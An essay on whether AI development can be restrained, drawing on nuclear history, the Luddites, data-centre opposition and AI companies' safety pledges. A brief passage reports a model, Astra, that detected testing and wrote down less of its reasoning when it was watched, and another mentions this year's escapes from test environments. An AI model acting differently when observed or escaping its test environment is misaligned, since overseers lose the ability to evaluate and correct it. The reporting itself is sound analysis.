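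Nuclear power shows that a country can greatly slow a valuable commercial technology without banning it or signing a treaty. Licensing rules required builders to show that each plant was safe, and investors lost interest as the cost of doing so rose. But restraint was much easier because utilities could burn coal and gas instead, as Barnett and colleagues point out. A country that built fewer reactors also did not fear conquest by one that built more.

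Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, which suggests that many people died where countries held back from nuclear power and burned coal instead. That restraint may not last. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart, to help power data centres.

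### How AI differs

Governments built the bomb and have guarded it ever since, whereas companies build AI and, as Gibbons points out, make money by spreading it as widely and quickly as they can. She also notes that voters elect an American president but not the heads of AI companies. Private ownership makes a voluntary halt less likely, because investors and customers are waiting for the next model. But it may make a compulsory halt easier within a single country, because a government can fine a company or refuse it a licence, which nobody could do to the Manhattan Project. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before international schemes.

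The bomb and AI also give different kinds of advantage. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises continuously with its quality. Once a country has enough bombs to survive an attack and strike back, more bombs add little. Nobody knows of a similar point with AI. This weakens the comparison with SALT. The superpowers could accept a rough balance, but a country that thinks a lead in AI could become permanent has much less reason to accept one.

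AI also doesn't need anything quite like plutonium. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, attributes the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the difficulty of making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Oh adds that data centres are far smaller than enrichment plants and so harder to monitor, but that is doubtful for the largest ones, and Daley treats data centres and their power supplies as fairly visible. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, but ordinary businesses use them too, and a thief can copy a finished model. An agreement that limits who can train frontier models would therefore be harder to maintain than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

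Limits on AI would also be harder to verify than limits on missiles. Amodei has offered SALT as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He is right that satellites could not enforce such a limit, though inspectors or devices inside the data centre might. The history of SALT also suggests that if governments limit computing power, companies will put more effort into better training methods, just as the superpowers responded to limits on missiles by putting more warheads on each one.

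The taboo against using nuclear weapons may be the part of the nuclear record that applies least to AI. It grew after the world saw what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it forbids an act that everyone can recognise. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and more than a billion people use it. The *Foreign Affairs* article in Minval Politika argues that this year's escapes from test environments are unlikely to sustain political pressure, because they have done little damage and are remote from most people's lives. Nuclear testing was much easier to campaign against because it left strontium in children's teeth.

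Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is instructive. Despite the differences, realists can still argue that scientists' objections are unlikely to stop a government that thinks a weapon decisive and fears that a rival will get it first. Supporters of restraint can reply that a technology nobody can uninvent need not spread to everyone who could build it, provided that the strongest powers want to prevent this and offer the others something in return.

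The history of nuclear weapons cannot settle whether the leading powers would give up a technology that threatened its own builders. Truman and Stalin feared each other's weapons, but neither had reason to think his own might act against him.

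## What the Luddites show

Textile machinery, like AI and unlike nuclear weapons, was introduced by private firms to make money, and their competitors often had to follow. The workers who broke these machines between 1811 and 1816 became known as Luddites, after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, smashed his knitting frame with a hammer when someone criticised his work. People now use the word for anyone who objects to a new technology, usually to suggest that the objection is ignorant and futile. The Luddites were not ignorant, and although they failed to stop the machines, they won more than most people remember.

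### Three regions and three machines

The unrest began during an economic depression. Britain's blockade of Napoleon's Europe had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 made food expensive. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes how the conflict differed from region to region.

In the East Midlands, framework knitters made stockings on frames that most of them rented. The frames were not new, but the knitters objected to using wide ones to make flat cloth, which workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. This took less skill, so merchants could give the work to women and apprentices, and the knitters thought the poor product was ruining their trade. They demanded the old piece rates and properly made stockings. They also cited a royal charter that they believed allowed the destruction of frames making fraudulent goods. On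 11 March 1811, after a protest in Nottingham, a crowd broke 50 frames in the village of Arnold. When Luddites attacked a merchant's house that November, they smashed his wide frames but left the standard ones alone.

The threats worked for a while. Two weeks after the attack at Arnold, the Nottingham merchants recommended paying the old rates, and when that agreement broke down in the autumn, some of them offered more. But nobody could make every merchant keep to a voluntary agreement, and the attacks resumed.

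In Yorkshire the Luddites objected to the machine itself. Croppers were skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears, and the new shearing frames would have destroyed their trade. By early April 1812, after about six weeks of attacks, most of the small workshops that had bought shearing frames had taken them down or lost them. The large mills were much harder to attack. On 12 April William Cartwright and a guard of soldiers drove Luddites away from his fortified mill at Rawfolds, and two of the attackers died. Later that month Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

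As long as mills like Cartwright's kept their machines, the small workshops had to mechanise again or lose their customers. The croppers could therefore frighten most employers in their trade and still lose because a few held out. Dafoe describes the same competitive pressure between nations that these employers faced within one county.

Amid food riots and radical political protests, cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked factories that used power looms. On 24 April they burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms. One firm gave up its power looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover its losses.

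### The government's answer

The knitters also tried to change the law. In April 1812 they quickly collected more than 10,000 signatures on a petition asking Parliament to prevent fraud and abuses in their trade. Parliament weakened the resulting bill, and the House of Lords rejected it in July. The croppers had already lost their campaign in 1809, when Parliament repealed the old laws regulating the woollen industry. Workers could not legally form unions either, since Parliament had banned them in 1799, as Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* points out.

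In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The maximum sentence had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. The poet Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the Lords, and Nottingham's town clerk warned that his informants would stop talking if their evidence could get someone hanged. The government sent at least 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in 1808. With local militia, the total may have reached 35,000. Magistrates used spies and night arrests, and probably torture. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

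Attacks continued here and there until 1816, when a gang wrecked more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon, where he had already acquired a mill.

### Whether they opposed technology

In *The machine breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of protest "collective bargaining by riot." The knitters worked in scattered villages, had little money to live on during a strike, and were easy to replace, but if they broke the frames, their replacements couldn't work either. Coal miners in Northumberland had burned pit machinery in the 1740s, though they had nothing against it, and won a large pay rise. In Lancashire around 1780, rioters destroyed large spinning machines suited only to factories and spared the smaller ones that people could use at home.

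E. P. Thompson, whom Randall quotes, placed Luddism in the period when Parliament was abolishing laws that had protected workers and imposing free markets on them against their will. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the technology journalist Brian Merchant similarly argues that the Luddites objected to factory owners using machines to cut wages and degrade work, and he compares those owners with today's technology companies.

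This account fits the knitters best. Evidence from the other regions better supports the older view that Luddites wanted to stop technical progress. An informant reported that the Lancashire weavers were "determined to do away with those steam looms," and the Yorkshire croppers demanded the removal of shearing frames, not higher pay for the people who worked them. Randall rejects the idea that Luddites were blindly hostile to technology, but calls resistance to labour-saving machines the one thing that defined the movement.

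The Luddites objected to particular machines that threatened their livelihoods, and in two of the three regions they wanted those machines gone. This difference between regions matters for AI because workers whose employer uses AI to cut piece rates may be content with better pay and rules on its use, but such rules would help them much less if a model could do their whole job.

### Whether they were right about their interests

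The economist David Ricardo, who had no sympathy for riots, came to think that workers had good reason to fear machines. Modern estimates mostly support him for the first few decades of industrialization. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Wages began to catch up around 1840, when a Luddite aged 25 in 1812 would have been 53. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

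Allen explains the delay through investment. New machines made capital more profitable, so owners' share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. They reinvested much of that income. Once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages grew along with output. On this account, the early inequality helped to pay for the later growth, though some people did not live to see it.

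Other economic historians dispute these figures. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen says, so that workers gained more than capitalists. Allen finds Clark's numbers unconvincing. Others have blamed bad harvests, the war with Napoleon and the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer data and agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay. But he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because prices rose at different rates for the goods workers bought and the goods they made. Suppose pay rises by 30%, the price of what firms sell by 10%, and the price of what workers buy by 20%. Relative to the firm's prices, pay has risen by 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10), but workers can buy only 8% more (1.30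 ÷ 1.20). If Crafts is right, employers took less of the gain than Allen thinks, but workers' living standards still lagged behind output per worker.

National averages also hide what happened to the Luddites' own trades. In 1817, petitioners told Parliament that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire had grown from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462. They said that of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only some. The petitioners wanted help, so they had a reason to exaggerate, and some of the unemployment may have come from poor trade after the war. Even so, the croppers had correctly predicted what the machines would do to them, though they would have been wrong to expect their grandchildren to be poorer too.

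### The Swing riots

Farm labourers were more successful in 1830 than the Luddites had been. Many depended on threshing, beating the grain out of harvested wheat by hand, for up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, often in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but the government carried out only 19.

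Poverty, bad weather and news of revolutions abroad also contributed to the unrest. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared 9,674 parishes to find out how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth located machines by searching government surveys of farming and old newspaper advertisements for farms for sale or lease with a thresher. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a known machine and in 13.6% of the others.

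This comparison could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared a riot. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected the number of machines but had no other link to unrest, and chose soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more threshing machines and, in 1830, more riots, but they had not been more riotous before the machines spread.

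By this method, each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to missing data. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers had advertised one. The larger number still looks too high to take literally, because wheat-growing parishes may have differed in other ways. But the study is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots. The link was only about a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work.

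Hobsbawm thinks the labourers' attacks on threshing machines were probably the most successful machine-breaking of all. The labourers soon lost the pay rises they had won, but the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. He cannot tell how much of this was the labourers' doing, because many farmers disliked the machines too. Some left theirs out for the rioters to break, and some magistrates advised people to stop using them. The machines were not yet a great bargain, and a farmer who did without one was in little danger of ruin. Violence could delay a technology that employers only half wanted, but it did not stop the spread of power looms, whose number in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to some 250,000 by 1850.

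### Whose side the state took

Hobsbawm asks how employers imposed machines that most of the public disliked, and answers, "By means of the state." The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey makes a similar argument in *The Technology Trap* (2019). For centuries, rulers had often blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared unrest more than they valued the extra output. After weavers rioted in the west of England in 1726 and 1727, Parliament approved an agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. By 1812 the government sided with the factory owners. Frey attributes this change partly to the growing political power of merchants and manufacturers, and partly to competition between nations, which put any nation that held back at a disadvantage.

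The explanation based on political power is encouraging for people who want to restrain AI, because voters can change a government, but the one based on competition is discouraging. In 1779, after rioters wrecked spinning machines in Lancashire, local magistrates resolved that destroying the machines in Britain would only transfer them to other countries. Bessent now says much the same about AI and China. The magistrates had a point, since Slater was spinning cotton in Rhode Island within about a decade. But competition did not force Parliament to reject the knitters' bill, which would have required stockings to be honestly made and left most of the machines running.

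Later generations got the protection the Luddites were denied. Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824. In 1833 it barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Many working men in towns gained the vote in 1867, and many in the countryside in 1884. Unions gradually stopped trying to keep machines out and instead tried to "capture" them, in Hobsbawm's word, so that members worked them at union rates.

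Moral argument played a part in this. Parliament passed the early factory laws when few workers could vote, after reformers had publicised the condition of children in the mills. It helped that many landowners resented the mill owners and lost nothing by regulating them. The laws changed who worked the machines and for how long, but didn't stop the machines from spreading. They probably had less effect on wages, which according to Allen rose mainly because investment had caught up.

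The later gains are a weaker precedent for AI if it replaces most workers. A union could bargain over a power loom because the loom still needed someone to mind it, and a strike would stop the mill. Workers replaced by AI would lose that bargaining power, which is what worries Leicht.

### Opposition to data centres

AI companies also depend on data centres, which local people can oppose. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, counts American data centre projects that have met local resistance. The Independent's *Big Tech's fast-expanding plans for data centers* reports that opponents blocked or delayed 20 proposals worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, two-thirds of those Data Center Watch was tracking. The projects blocked or delayed in all of 2025 were worth about $156 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle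 to US Data Center Expansion* (2026).

Resistance then spread quickly. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states by the end of March. Those 75 projects were blocked in the first three months of 2026 alone. In the next quarter, the number of blocked projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

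The residents are mostly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, not superintelligence. They have used legal means, with some success. Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* reports that Tulsa's city council suspended data centre construction until the end of 2026, and that San Marcos refused to rezone land for a 200-megawatt site. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres until October 2027, but the governor vetoed it. Microsoft now lists community opposition among the risks it reports to investors.

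These figures do not show how much the opposition has slowed AI, because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones and don't record whether a developer turned away by one town built in another. Heathcoat moved his lace machines from Loughborough to Devon, and a company with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend can look for another site too. Moving still takes time, especially where a new site has to wait for a power connection.

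Even a large disruption might cause only a short delay. Suppose a company plans to double its computing capacity in a year, from 100 units to 200, but local opposition holds up a quarter of the new capacity. The company would end the year with 175 units and, if it kept growing at the same rate, reach 200 a little over two months late. The delay would be longer if the blocked site was the only one big enough to train the next model.

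Local opposition therefore probably moves more data centres than it stops, though it also lets residents demand that companies pay for their own power lines or use less water. Companies would find a national moratorium much harder to avoid, but the federal government and many states still want the data centres built.

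## Do safety missions inside AI companies survive competition?

While residents and voters put pressure on AI companies from outside, some founders tried to restrain their own companies by writing safety into charters, policies and share structures. These commitments are easy to keep while a company is small and its models are weak. The useful evidence comes from times when keeping one would have meant losing money, staff or a lead over rivals.

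### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published a Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that developers would race to build AGI without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." The promise would typically take effect when the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

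OpenAI promised to step aside for a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI, but it would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was. It also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to be effective, which gave it a permanent reason not to step aside. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as one of the things that kept the company's incentives sound.

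The condition for OpenAI's promise to step aside and help a competitor may soon be met. One of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as early as 2027, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, would be the obvious candidate for help. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise. Even so, OpenAI seems unlikely to keep it.

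### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had clear legal authority to do so.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

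The evidence is mixed on whether this was a case of safety losing to money, as people often describe it. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. The episode is better evidence of the limits of the board's power, because the directors could dismiss a chief executive but could not run a company whose staff were ready to leave together. A board that tried to halt a dangerous project might face the same threat.

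In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It gave up that idea after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who insisted that the nonprofit keep control, and completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on questions of safety. But OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' returns, which investors disliked. It had earlier defended the cap as a way to avoid being tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

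OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, reducing it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, stresses that the word "safely" disappeared. The change seems less significant than Gioino's headline implies, because the 2018 Charter stated the mission in almost the same words, also without "safely".

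### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's first framework for catastrophic risks, published in December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if safeguards had reduced the model's risk to "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

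The clause makes some sense, because blocking dangerous help in ChatGPT protects fewer people if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. But it also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If several companies had such a clause, one reckless release could loosen safeguards across the industry.

OpenAI has still accepted some delay. According to 80,000 Hours, the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more tests. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

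### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published its AI Principles, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. In them it promised not to develop weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms, though it remained free to do other military work.

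The Maven contract was tiny for Google. The pledge put more money at stake that October, when Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won.

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of uses of AI it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and arguing that democracies should lead. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use a year earlier, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons.

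Google's pledge lasted more than six years, but its withdrawal from Maven did not stop the programme. By March 2026 the military could use Maven to manage every step from choosing a target to striking it, according to the Center for AI Safety. Twenty people could do targeting work that had once needed 2,000, and the system's AI model came from Anthropic. As the realist would have predicted, the staff changed what Google did and the Pentagon found other suppliers.

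### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules, in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind.

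The company has revised the policy repeatedly, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the pause, adds a threshold for automated AI research, and lengthens the interval between full tests from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds thresholds, but drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
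| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Makes any promise to delay depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
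| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated research and lets fewer employees see the unredacted risk reports |

Some of the early changes were reasonable corrections. Anthropic (2026) admitted that in the policy's first year it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. These lapses posed little danger. The change to version 2.2 looks more convenient, because Anthropic made it in the same month it had to put the stricter safeguards into effect.

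Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that the catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies if even one competitor close to the frontier is careless.

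This makes the promise much weaker than it may sound. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard. The chance that all four meet it is only about 41% (0.8⁴), even though each one probably does.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards that later models would need were probably beyond any single company, and the think tank RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic thought that defining the later safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would defeat the purpose. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

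Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that nine months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the kind of threshold for which it had written the original promise. Anthropic counts automated research as dangerous when AI helps to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. If developers normally increased the effective computing power behind their models ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic based its statement to investors on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model met the threshold by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already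 met the threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met when it could have kept disputing it. But under the 2023 policy, that finding could have led to a pause. The current policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors are demonstrably safe, and Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart. The policy still requires reports and outside review. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR thought the public version of the August report understated how fast the company's work was accelerating, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

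### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic was already a military supplier when it clashed with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety pledge, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax these restrictions.

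After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract, labelled it a "supply chain risk" and signed an agreement with OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety says that OpenAI's contract allows autonomous "kill chains", the steps from choosing a target to attacking it. Altman said that the agreement respected OpenAI's limits on mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to take the same position as Anthropic.

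The lost contract was worth at most $200 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion between July and September, so the contract was worth a little over 1% of one quarter's income. The label was a much bigger threat, because it could drive away defence contractors that used Claude. Anthropic could not have known in February how little its business would suffer, so the refusal is evidence that it would risk money for a principle.

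Anthropic's refusal may not be permanent. Its stated objection to autonomous weapons was that its models were not yet reliable enough, and better models could remove that objection. Its objection to domestic surveillance does not depend on how well the technology works, so that ban should be easier to maintain.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic also tried to protect its mission through its ownership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission and the people it affects alongside shareholders'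 profits. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in the filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that mission.

The trust can choose a majority of the board, but it has less power than that suggests. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, only through the directors it chooses. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board, so it had chosen half of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

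A larger problem is that the trust mainly protects Anthropic from its shareholders, but the company gave up its promise to pause mainly because of competition. Trustees who sincerely believe Anthropic must stay near the frontier to do any good would have approved the same change. Under Anthropic's rules, the board must consult the trust before revising the scaling policy but doesn't need its consent.

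Version 3.0 did give the trust one stronger power. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model mainly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This is a useful check on the participation argument because people without shares in the company must also accept the reasoning. But the trust is not yet known to have blocked a model, and OpenAI's board lost its own strong formal powers after using them. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

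### Specific refusals and promises to slow down

The outcomes so far fall into a rough pattern:

| Commitment | Type | Main pressure | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: help a safer rival finish first | Give up ground in the race | Losing the race | Unused, and missing from the 2026 principles |
| OpenAI: keep strict safeguards whatever rivals do | Give up ground in the race | Rivals' releases | Conditional since 2025 |
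| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Give up ground in the race | Rivals' progress | Conditional after 29 months |
| OpenAI: no military use | Specific refusal | Government customers | Dropped in 2024 |
| Google: no weapons | Specific refusal | Government customers and rivals | Dropped after more than six years |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Specific refusal | The Pentagon's threats | Held when tested |
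| Anthropic: filters against biological weapons | Specific safeguard | Annoyed customers | In force since May 2025 |

Specific commitments will probably last longer, for three reasons. A company can estimate what it will lose by refusing one customer, while its losses from a pause grow with every month that rivals keep working. Employees and journalists can also recognise a breach more easily. Most people understand what it means to sell an autonomous weapon, but even experts disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous research. Finally, a specific refusal seldom makes a company fall behind its rivals, and sometimes helps it recruit.

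Yet Google's pledge and OpenAI's military ban were both specific, and neither held. The seven commitments in the table are also far too few to prove a rule. Two of them held, and both were among the four specific ones. If the type of commitment made no difference, this would still happen 29% of the time, because 6 of the 21 possible pairs contain only specific commitments. The three companies involved also compete with one another, so the cases are not independent, and someone else might classify them differently.

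In the table, the type of commitment also varies with the type of pressure. Governments and customers opposed the specific refusals, while competition from rivals worked against the promises to accept a competitive disadvantage. Perhaps Anthropic can resist an angry customer but not a faster competitor, and narrow wording has little to do with it. A narrow rule that clearly made a company lose its lead would help separate these explanations. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos models comes closest, but the company gave up only part of its lead.

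Companies also meet some goals that they never made binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. This work is useful, but it also helps Anthropic sell its models safely, so it shows little about what the company would do for safety if doing so weakened its competitive position.

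### Whether the revision was sensible

Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, it hoped other companies would adopt similar ones and governments would follow. Several companies did publish frameworks, and OpenAI and Meta also promised in some form to stop if their technology outran their safeguards. But those promises were voluntary too, OpenAI had since reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival did without them, and Congress passed no law that would have made everyone stop together. On this view, Anthropic could not count on anyone else to stop, so it would have gained nothing by keeping its own promise.

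Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. He accepts that many people thought Anthropic could not back out of its commitments, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that employees had never described the promise as conditional on what other companies did, and that adding this condition was a "massive" change.

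The commenter seems right about what most people understood. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz writes that these people had made important decisions based on the promises, and calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments. The loss of trust matters beyond Anthropic because companies that want to slow down together will have to believe one another's promises.

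Even if the revision was sensible, Anthropic conceded much of the realist's argument by making it. Everyone knew in 2023 that Anthropic had competitors, and a promise to pause was valuable because competition would push the company to continue. If the promise lapses because of that pressure, a company's beliefs about safety can guide how it competes but not whether it stays in the race. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as requiring enough mitigation to keep risk acceptable. The new policy lets Anthropic accept more risk when its rivals do.

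The concession has limits. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon and still runs filters that annoy paying biologists, which is evidence against the common realist claim that competition makes moral commitments worthless. It also says it would delay its models if every competitor could show that its own were safe, a promise that would be valuable if anyone could check the condition. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards such a law. This suggests that he doesn't fully trust the company's mission to survive competition without one.

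## Have appeals, letters and resignations changed what AI companies do?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

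No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so for a time it may have done what the letter asked. But he did not present this as a concession, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, less than four months after the letter appeared, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

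In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not commit them to any action, and all three companies went on to train larger models.

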